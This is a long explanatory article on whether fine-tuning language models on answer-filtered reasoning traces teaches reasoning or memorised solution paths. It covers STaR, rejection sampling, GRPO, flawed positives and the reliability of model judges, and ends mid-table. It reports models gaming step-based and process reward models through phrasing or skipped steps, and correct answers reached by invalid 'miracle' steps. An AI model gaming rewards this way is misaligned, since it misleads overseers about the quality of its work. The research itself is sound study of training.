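# Does training on filtered reasoning traces teach language models to reason, or to repeat solution paths?

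## What is training on filtered reasoning traces, and what would memorising look like?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given a passage of text. It produces an answer by choosing a word, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Since about 2022, developers have made such models better at mathematics, programming and science by training them on reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that language models write before their final answers. The developers collect many traces, discard those that fail a check (most often a comparison of the final answer with a known one) and train a model to produce text like the rest.

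Training on filtered reasoning traces raises test scores, but it is harder to tell what the model learns. It may have learned a method that works on new problems, memorised solution paths that fit familiar ones, or started using an existing ability more often. Checking final answers is not enough to tell which, because a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps.

For example, someone could strike out the two 6s in 16/64 and get 1/4, which is the right answer from an invalid method. The same trick gives correct values for 19/95 (1/5), 26/65 (2/5) and 49/98 (4/8), but it turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A sound solution divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by their common factor, 16. Suppose a language model sometimes writes the sound solution to such problems and sometimes the digit-cancelling one. Both traces for 16/64 end in the same correct answer, but a model that imitated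 the sound one would answer 12/24 differently from a model that imitated the other.

### How a model learns from a trace

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a trace, the program usually samples, meaning it draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model calculated. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens turn up more often, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). Because sampling is random, one model can produce many different traces for the same problem. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

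A base model is a model after general pretraining on large amounts of text and before any training on traces or instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given example texts. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, write out the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, for a problem $x$ and an example trace $y^*$ of $T$ tokens:

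$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the trace's next token after reading the problem and all the earlier tokens of the trace. If the cancelling trace for 16/64 begins with the word "Cancel" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1, the word adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only about 0.1. A word from the sound trace with the same starting probability would add the same amount, because the formula has no term for whether a step is valid. Any preference for sound steps therefore has to come from the choice of traces, which the filter makes.

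*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, distinguishes two sources of traces. In distillation, a weaker model (the student) trains on correct solutions from a stronger one (the teacher). In "self-evolution", a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual distillation setup, in which a very large model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace for each problem in a dataset of problems and answers, and the students are a small fraction of its size. The source affects what training could add, because a teacher's trace may contain steps that the student would almost never have written, while a model's own traces contain only steps that it did write, though perhaps rarely.

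### What the filter checks

An outcome filter keeps any trace whose final answer is correct, even if some of its steps are invalid. A step filter keeps or weights a trace by the quality of its intermediate steps. Of the two traces for 16/64, an outcome filter keeps both, while a step filter drops the one that cancels digits. A flawed positive is a trace with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step. The traces that cancel digits in 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98 are flawed positives.

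An outcome filter removes a bad step wherever that step makes the answer wrong. Leaving out zeros, there are 360 fractions smaller than 1 in which a two-digit numerator ends with the digit that begins a two-digit denominator. Cancelling that digit gives the correct value for exactly four of them. If a model wrote one cancelling trace for each fraction, an outcome filter would discard 356. The other four would enter the training data as successes, without the failures that would have been evidence against the method. How much this matters depends on which problems are in the set. With all 360 fractions and some sound traces for each, the student sees far more division than cancelling. But there would be no evidence against cancelling if the set contained only the four fractions for which it works.

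A step filter needs a way to judge each step, and in formal logic a program can do this. *LogicTrack* (2026) keeps a trace for training only if the answer is correct and every step passes both a syntactic and a semantic check. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a model to support its answers with calls to a logic solver, then grades the traces. It uses the gold traces for SFT. Silver traces may reach the correct answer but with weaker support, and a later training stage lowers the probability of both silver and rejected traces. An outcome filter would have grouped the silver traces that had correct answers with the gold ones. No such program exists for most steps in ordinary prose mathematics, so developers use either another language model as a judge or a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution.

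### STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), describes the training loop that later methods adapt. They started with GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model), a set of problems with answers but no worked solutions, and a handful of worked examples (ten for everyday-knowledge questions).

1. Put the worked examples in front of each problem and let the model write a trace and an answer by greedy decoding.
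2. Keep the trace if its answer matches the known one.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. If the new trace ends in that answer, keep it and delete the hint from the stored text.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the kept traces. Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original each time, instead of training the latest version further, to avoid overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely).
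5. Use the fine-tuned model to write the next round of traces, and continue until accuracy stops rising.

They called step 3 rationalisation. Without it, the loop stops improving the model, because a problem the model fails yields no trace to train on. In their notation, ordinary generation draws a trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, while rationalisation draws from $p(r \mid x, y)$, which conditions on both the problem and its answer. This lets the model train on hard problems, but it also weakens the filter. A model that fails on 16/64 and then sees "1/4" in the prompt can pass with any text that reaches 1/4, and striking out the 6s is about the shortest such text. The stored example then reads as though the model had produced the trace without seeing the answer.

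STaR's gains were large for their time. With worked examples in the prompt but no training, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit additions right. One round of training with rationalisation raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy on sums of one- to five-digit numbers was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without traces. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 68.8% without rationalisation and 60.0% for training on answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR reached 10.7% and training on answers alone 5.8%, and rationalisation hardly helped.

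After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums of those lengths. Memorised solutions could not have supplied those answers, so the model seems to have learned a procedure for column addition. However, a wrong step in column addition almost always produces a wrong total, so a filter that checks only the final answer removes nearly all the traces that a step-by-step filter would. This does not hold for multiple-choice questions, where one guess in five is right and a trace with faulty reasoning can therefore pass the filter.

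In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) simplified the loop to a single round and sampled many more traces per problem, a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, then sampled 100 traces per problem at temperature 0.7. They discarded traces with a wrong answer and traces whose calculations failed when a program recomputed them, which combined an outcome filter with a partial step filter. When several traces shared the same list of equations, they kept only one. They then started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the human solutions and the surviving traces together. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

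Yuan and colleagues concluded that the gain comes from the number of distinct correct paths per problem. LLaMA-7B generated an average of 53.3 correct traces per problem, but these contained only 5.25 different lists of equations. Training on all the correct traces, including duplicates, gave about the same accuracy as training on only the distinct ones. When the researchers pooled traces from four models, the number of distinct paths per problem rose to 12.84, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose to 49.3%.

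The comparison with duplicates is good evidence that volume alone was not the cause. The claim about distinctness is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because Yuan and colleagues counted 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different paths, and because the pooled and single-model sets differed in which models wrote the traces as well as in how varied the traces were. The test problems were also in distribution, meaning they came from the same source as the training problems; out-of-distribution problems come from a source that differs in some stated way. Training on more varied paths to familiar kinds of problem might teach a general method, or it might only cover more of the paths needed for the test.

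Yuan and colleagues' largest sampling model, LLaMA-33B, got an average of 88.7 of its 100 samples per training problem right, but these contained only 2.78 distinct paths. Training the model on them did not help (54.5% accuracy, against 54.6% before). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the model had largely memorised the human solutions and was reproducing them. Such traces all pass the filter because they are correct. The same model improved to 57.9% when trained on the pooled traces of several models, so the problem was its own samples rather than its size.

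The recipe behind STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning is still standard. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports a round of rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the resulting dataset had about 800,000 samples and names Alibaba and Xiaomi among the companies that followed the same plan. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes rejection sampling on a teacher's programming traces, which left 1.2 million traces in Python alone. For science problems, a language model also judged the quality of the reasoning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for physical-world agents, reports sampling four attempts per question and keeping about a million traces.

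Later work also uses particular features of STaR. In *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, every round of SFT restarts from the same base checkpoint and uses all the verified traces collected so far. One of the methods compared in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) closely resembles STaR's rationalisation. For each problem the model fails, the method samples eight traces with the reference answer provided, keeps the acceptable ones and leaves the guidance out of the training text.

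Developers now use more kinds of filter, and some check neither answers nor steps. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA removed all reasoning traces shorter than 5,000 tokens. Lambert's chapter *Rejection Sampling* calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in its field, and describes a version in which the filter is a reward model, a model trained to score whole answers. SFT is also rarely the only training stage. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trains each specialist model with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and finally merges the specialists into one model. It is therefore hard to tell from a finished model what the filtered traces taught it, and the evidence has to come from experiments that vary the traces and hold everything else fixed.

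### Fine-tuning on correct samples as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on the model's own attempts, rewarded by an automatic check of the answer. The model samples several rollouts for a problem, a program gives each a reward, commonly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an update makes the rewarded rollouts more probable. No example solution is needed. This sounds like a different kind of training from SFT on filtered traces, but the two are close relatives. With $r(x,y)$ as the reward for trace $y$ on problem $x$, the direction in which to change the model so as to raise its expected reward (the policy gradient) is

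$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$$\approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The first line uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. The second replaces the expectation with an average over $K$ sampled traces. Traces with reward 0 drop out of the sum, just as an outcome filter would remove them, leaving the SFT gradient on the correct traces, up to a constant factor. Zelikman and colleagues gave this derivation for STaR, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) likewise writes the gradient of rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the SFT gradient multiplied by an indicator of correctness.

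The match with a policy gradient is exact only for the first update, while the traces still come from the model being updated. STaR takes many steps on one batch, decodes greedily instead of sampling, and restarts from the original model each round, so it only approximates a policy gradient. Traces from a teacher are still weighted 0 or 1, but the sum no longer estimates the gradient of the student's expected reward, because the samples come from a different model.

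RLVR also uses failures, which SFT on correct traces leaves out. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, each rollout's weight is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the binary-reward formula that Woodward and colleagues derive gives each correct one a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct traces more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every weight is zero and the problem has no further effect, whereas SFT would go on raising the probability of traces for a problem that the model already solves. Neither method distinguishes between the two solutions of 16/64, because the trace that cancels digits reaches the same correct answer, and earns the same reward, as the one that divides by 16.

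### Three hypotheses about what the training does

One possibility is that training on filtered traces teaches a procedure, meaning a way of choosing steps from a problem's structure that also works when the numbers, wording, length or required method change. Repeated division is such a procedure for reducing fractions. For 26/65, dividing 65 by 26 leaves a remainder of 13, and dividing 26 by 13 leaves no remainder. The largest common factor is therefore 13, and the fraction reduces to 2/5. For 16/64 one division is enough, while longer numbers may need many. A student who has learned this procedure will reduce 12/24 to 1/2 and 1001/1183 to 11/13.

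Alternatively, the student memorises sequences of steps that work only on problems close to those it learned them from. It then does well on fraction problems like the ones in its training data and fails on others, even when its traces look fluent. On this hypothesis, training on more distinct paths helps because they cover more problems.

According to the elicitation hypothesis, the training adds no ability but makes the model more likely to use one it already had. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. If a base model reduces a given fraction correctly in 5% of its attempts, it has a $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, chance of getting it right at least once in 50 attempts. Training that raises the single-attempt rate from 5% to 60% therefore raises the 50-attempt rate only from about 92% to nearly 100%.

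Elicitation is a plausible explanation when a model trains on its own samples, because the filter can only keep what the model has already produced. In partial support of this, Zelikman and colleagues report that STaR needs a model with some initial success, and that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. Over many rounds, however, training may do more than elicit existing abilities. Without rationalisation, the model generally did poorly on sums of $n$ digits until it had become good at sums of $n-1$ digits, so each round built on what the previous one had made probable. The final model was much better at addition than the starting model, whose accuracy on sums of three or more digits was close to zero. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that almost never succeeds in one attempt might still succeed at least once in a thousand. When the traces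 come from a teacher, they can include steps that are new to the student, so the argument from the model's own samples does not apply.

The answer need not be the same in every case. A single training run might elicit multiplication that the model already does reliably, teach it to look for common factors, and make it memorise solutions to a few hundred popular problems.

### Grades of memorising

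There are different degrees of memorising, and they fail at different points. At the lowest degree, the student reproduces exact text. It can reduce 16/64 by repeating the trace it saw in training, but it can't reduce 17/68 because it has no memorised trace for that question.

A student may instead learn a template with changeable numbers. From "16 goes into 64 four times, so the answer is 1/4", it keeps the wording and leaves gaps for the numbers. This template works for 17/68, 19/95 and 12/24, but fails on 26/65 because 65 is not a multiple of 26.

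At a still higher level, the student learns a method tied to a problem type. For example, it carries out repeated division correctly whenever a question contains the words "reduce to lowest terms". But when it is told that 26 of a school's 65 pupils cycle, and asked for the smallest group with the same proportion of cyclists, it does not connect the question with fractions. Whether this counts as memorising depends partly on how the word is defined. The calculation is sound and general, but the student has stored a link between a kind of question and a kind of answer.

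*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions slightly differently. It reserves "memorization" for near-exact recall of text and uses "comprehension" for the completion of learned patterns, which survives rewording and small changes. For example, a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to work out the next one, while a model that has seen ten thousand may need only "muscle memory". Templates clearly count as "comprehension" in this sense, and methods tied to a problem type probably often do too. The paper defines reasoning as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the intermediate results. Repeated division meets that definition, since each remainder determines the next division and a remainder of zero ends the work. Under this scheme, one correct answer reveals little about whether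 a model reasoned, because the same question can test reasoning in one model and recall in another, depending on what each has trained on.

Digit-cancelling does not fit on this ladder because it is neither recall nor sound reasoning. A student that has picked up the trick applies a short rule to fractions it has never met, in any wording. The rule can even give correct answers for longer fractions: cancelling the matching 6s in 166/664 gives 1/4, and cancelling the 6 in 165/462 gives 15/42. But the rule is wrong, since cancelling the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Evidence that a student applies the same steps to new problems therefore rules out the lower grades of memorising but does not show that the steps are valid. A test can separate the trick from real reduction only if it includes fractions on which the two give different answers.

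## How often does a correct answer rest on a flawed derivation?

How often a flawed derivation passes an outcome filter depends on how easy the answers are to guess and how hard the problems are for the model.

### The share of flawed positives among kept traces

Suppose that a fraction $s$ of a model's attempts at a problem are sound, and therefore right. The remaining $1-s$ contain an invalid step, and each of these has a probability $g$ of ending in the right answer anyway. The filter keeps every sound attempt and a fraction $g$ of the unsound ones, so the share of flawed positives among the kept traces is

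$$f = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

On true/false questions, $g$ is about 0.5. If half of 1,000 attempts are sound, the filter keeps 500 sound traces and 250 flawed ones, so $f$ is 33%. A problem with a numeric answer is harder to get right by accident. With $g = 0.02$ and the same $s$, the filter keeps 500 sound traces and 10 flawed ones, so $f$ is 2%. But if the numeric problem is so hard that only 5% of attempts are sound, the filter keeps 50 sound traces and 19 flawed ones, and $f$ rises to 28% even though $g$ has not changed.

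Hard problems therefore add flawed traces to the kept set even where guessing is rare. Drawing more samples does not lower the share of flawed traces, because sound and flawed traces grow in proportion. Balancing the data so that easier problems do not crowd out hard ones can raise that share. If a developer samples 1,000 attempts at each of the two problems, the easier numeric one and the hard one, and keeps everything that passes, 5% of the kept traces are flawed. If the developer instead keeps equal numbers of passing traces from each problem, the share rises to 15%.

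Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged the part of this problem that comes from guessing. In their conclusion to the STaR paper they say that tasks with high chance performance, such as yes/no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they leave the filtering of bad reasoning in such tasks as an open problem. Their own CommonsenseQA experiment gives an idea of the scale. Accuracy is easier to observe than $s$, so it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of the overall accuracy $a = s + (1-s)g$:

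$$f = \frac{g\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-g)}$$

Before training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the questions correctly with worked examples in its prompt. If its unsound attempts were right only as often as a random choice among five options, 43% of the traces that passed the filter were flawed. Simple heuristics, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% right without any reasoning. If unsound attempts did that well ($g = 0.3$), the flawed share would be 74%. These are estimates, but some of the published traces fit them. In one recurring pattern, the trace consists only of a statement that the answer must have the property named in the question and an unsupported claim that the correct option has it. Training on the kept traces still roughly doubled accuracy, so accuracy can rise even if many of the traces are flawed.

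Zelikman and colleagues also tried to collect more traces by sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. This produced more traces that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and models trained on these traces were consistently worse. On addition problems, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

### Measured shares

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the share directly. They took correct rollouts on the DAPO-Math problem set from three models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B) and used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps. It found them in 20–40% of the correct rollouts, depending on which model wrote them. These flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved, as the formula predicts.

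The formula fits the training results less well. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under RLVR, the share of its correct answers with flawed derivations should have fallen, but it stayed at around 30%. For the share to stay there while accuracy rises from, say, 20% to 60%, $g$, the chance that an unsound trace reaches the right answer, has to rise from 7% to 31%. Training may have made unsound traces more likely to reach right answers, which a reward for answers alone would encourage. Or the judge may have wrongly flagged a steady proportion of sound traces.

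Ding and colleagues also examined a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, after ordinary RLVR. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the judge marked the derivations behind 45.7% of correct answers as flawed. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the figure was 15.5%. Human reviewers checked 20 correct answers from each set and found flawed derivations in 10 from GPQA-Diamond and 4 from the AIME. The high GPQA-Diamond figure is unsurprising for a multiple-choice test, but the AIME figure needs explaining, because the model's accuracy of 38.9% there puts $g$ at about 9%, roughly ninety times the success rate of a random guess.

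Human labels from another project show the effect of difficulty more clearly. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions that reached the correct answer, taken from two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The annotators judged 14% of these solutions flawed on MATH500, the easiest of the four problem sets, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC (another school competition) and 53% on OlympiadBench, where answers can be whole formulas and random guessing almost never works.

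Newer models still sometimes reach correct answers through flawed derivations. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, collected responses from a range of models to 2,500 science, engineering and mathematics questions, and human annotators found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer by a flawed derivation. The share among correct responses must be higher, since the 17% counts wrong responses in the total. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 154 traces with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error.

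But only two of those 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. Eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that did not affect the result. In one of the two serious cases, the question asked how many of a system's eigenvalues lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right. About 1% of these models' correct answers lacked a valid argument. The rate of flawed positives therefore depends heavily on whether any false step counts or only one that the answer rests on.

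### How wrong steps reach right answers

Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on answers alone, then sorted its flawed positives into six types. A single trace can fall under several types.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0, when the solution is $x = 2$ | 34 |
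| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct $x = 1003$ after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

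A student that copied these traces would learn very different things from them. Dividing by $x$ without checking that it is nonzero works on most problems and fails only when $x$ could be zero. Cancelling digits fails on almost every problem. A miracle step contains no method to copy, so the student would learn only to write down an answer when the working has failed.

An example from Ding and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell these types apart. In an AIME problem, Alice chooses a set $A$ of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element is in $A$. His list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of $A$. An element $a$ accounts for $2^{a-1}$ of Bob's sets, so $A$ must be {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which sums to 55. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the wrong count, $2^{a-1} - 1$, and tried only sets of the form {1,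 2, …, $n$} for $A$. None gave a total of 2,024, but it chose $n = 10$ anyway and added the numbers from 1 to 10, which also gives 55. This could be a coincidence, or the model could have seen the answer in pretraining and worked towards it.

To test for such recall, Mang and colleagues made their model answer without showing any working and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. Sixty-four random guesses would include the correct AIME answer about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types.

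Mang and colleagues think that memorised question-answer pairs are a likely cause, though they note that the evidence is only correlational. Rough calculation could explain some of it. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall. Where recall is involved, the model has memorised the answer without the steps, which is different from memorising a solution path. Recall would also help explain why $g$ can be high on problems that nobody could guess.

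### How reliable are model judges?

Most of these figures depend on a model's judgment of each step, as do most step filters outside formal logic. Even people often disagree about where a derivation goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one.

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as their judge and report that it recognised sound solutions with 98% precision and 83% recall. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had marked as flawed, but also 93 of the 555 that they had marked as sound. About a quarter of the solutions it flagged were therefore false positives, and it flagged 45% of all solutions, whereas the annotators marked 35% as flawed.

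Small judges can be even stricter. In Ding and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 98% of flawed positives, but only 69% of its flags were correct, partly because it flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-32B, which supplied the 20–40% estimate, caught 91%, and 85% of its flags were correct. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of judges on logic and science problems, reports that process reward models miss more errors than general language models but raise fewer false alarms.

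Models from 2026 have had mixed results at detecting errors in reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small or fast models, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They classified 70–82% of individual steps correctly and found the first error in 58–64% of cases. Yeadon and colleagues compared eight judges on their physics traces. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73% of the traces with errors and passed 96% of the clean ones. The eight judges' average accuracy, with both kinds of trace weighted equally, was 64%, compared with 50% for chance.

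In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, giving the judges the correct answer raised error detection by 30 percentage points when the trace's answer was wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, detection did not improve, and the estimate was 8 points lower (with a margin of error that includes zero). The researchers then took traces with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were correct. The judges flagged these traces 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, although the reasoning had not changed. So the judges relied heavily on whether the trace's answer matched the one they were given. This is a problem for a step filter, because the answers always match in a flawed positive, and the judges in both Ding and colleagues' and Mang and colleagues' work had the correct answer.

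Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a harder test. When a response had a right answer but a flawed derivation, the open model GPT-OSS-120B detected the flaw 46% of the time, and four models built to check answers detected it only 5–12% of the time. To make the test difficult, the researchers had kept only responses on which GPT-OSS-120B gave inconsistent verdicts over eight tries.

A judge can also become less reliable once a model trains against it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which a model was trained with GRPO to maximize its score from a process reward model. When the researchers reworded the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had come from phrasing. Ding and colleagues had a related problem when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first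 error. Their model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, and its progress stalled.

### What happens when training penalises flawed positives

In a first trial, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) the same negative reward as wrong answers. The model's AIME score rose more slowly at first than under ordinary RLVR but ended much higher. They concluded that flawed positives help a weak model early on but hold it back once it can produce sound solutions.

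The way GRPO works offers a simple explanation for the slow start. Suppose a weak model attempts a hard problem eight times and gets only two right answers, both from flawed traces. If those two count as failures, all eight attempts have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If they count as successes, the model learns whatever was useful in them, along with the flaw. Flawed positives are most common on hard problems, but this is weaker evidence for the stepping-stone idea, because the share formula predicts it whether or not flawed positives help.

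Ding and colleagues' method, FAPO, automatically switches from encouraging flawed positives to penalizing them when sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones in a group. A sound rollout earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. With one sound rollout, two flawed positives and five wrong answers, the group's average is −0.5, so the flawed positives are above average and training makes them more likely. With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the average is +0.5 and training makes the flawed positives less likely.

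To find flawed positives (correct answers that rest on flawed derivations), the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on labels from Qwen3-32B. With this judge, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 54.8 over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, compared with 51.0 under ordinary RLVR. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 38.9 to 42.4, and the flawed share of its correct answers on that test fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, the flawed share fell less, from 45.7% to 42.0%.

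The timing of the switch affected the 7-billion-parameter model's score, which was 32.1 with ordinary RLVR and 36.8 with FAPO's default timing. The score was 34.6 when the switch came later, at two sound rollouts for every wrong one, and 39.6 when it came earlier, at one sound rollout for every two wrong ones. So if flawed positives do help at first, they seem to stop helping well before the model is reliable.

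Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule, which rewarded a response only if GPT-OSS-120B approved both its answer and its derivation. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised the average score over seven tests from 37.1 to 41.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 for a 14-billion-parameter model. However, the larger model's score on one of the tests, SuperGPQA, fell from 41.3 to 31.6. GPT-OSS-120B had missed more than half of the difficult flawed cases in the earlier test, so checking derivations can apparently improve training even when the checker misses many errors.

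Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric with requirements such as explicit checks of conditions and a stated link between steps. A small model trained on Gemini's marks scored each attempt. In the evaluation, the researchers counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had a right answer and a derivation that Gemini approved. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model trained with the outcome reward solved 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with the rubric reward solved 62.6%.

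Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, a 71% drop, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. These counts exclude every flawed solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so they do not include errors the rubrics could not catch.

The human labels suggest a smaller change. Annotators checked a sample with four responses per question from each model. Among the correct answers, they found 251 sound and 152 flawed solutions from the model trained on answers, and 304 sound and 153 flawed solutions from the model trained on rubrics. The flawed share fell only from 38% to 33%. Rubric training added sound solutions without reducing the number of flawed ones, perhaps partly because the model also reached correct answers on harder problems, where correct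 answers more often rest on flawed derivations.

All three methods improved test scores, which is good evidence that rewarding flawed positives in full harms training. But in each case the judgements came from a stronger model than the one being trained, either directly or through a smaller judge that had learned from the stronger model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge of mathematics rather than from removing flawed positives. Mang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their rubrics, but they could not afford to settle it by having Gemini score every solution directly, without a rubric.

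## Does choosing traces by the quality of their steps teach more than choosing by the answer?

Choosing traces by the quality of their steps usually produces a better student model than choosing by the answer if many of the discarded traces are flawed and enough good ones remain. Otherwise, choosing by the answer can work as well or better. The evidence comes from experiments that select training traces in different ways and compare the resulting models. A fair comparison would keep the problems, the source of the traces and the number of traces the same, but few studies do all three. The studies from 2022 to 2024 used far weaker models than today's, but they include some of the most direct tests.

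### Process and outcome feedback in 2022 and 2023

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, separately from trace error, the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Human annotators estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems per model.

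The most outcome-based method was essentially STaR. The researchers prompted the model with five worked examples, sampled 96 traces per problem and trained it on all those with correct answers, over several rounds. The most process-based method was SFT on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The researchers also trained a process reward model on human labels for the steps of 1,560 solutions, and an outcome reward model to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. A reward model could be used to select training traces, to pick one of 96 traces at test time, or both.

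| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own traces with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own traces with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own traces with the highest outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
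| Human solutions, then own traces with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then own traces with the highest outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then own traces built from the highest-scoring steps | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

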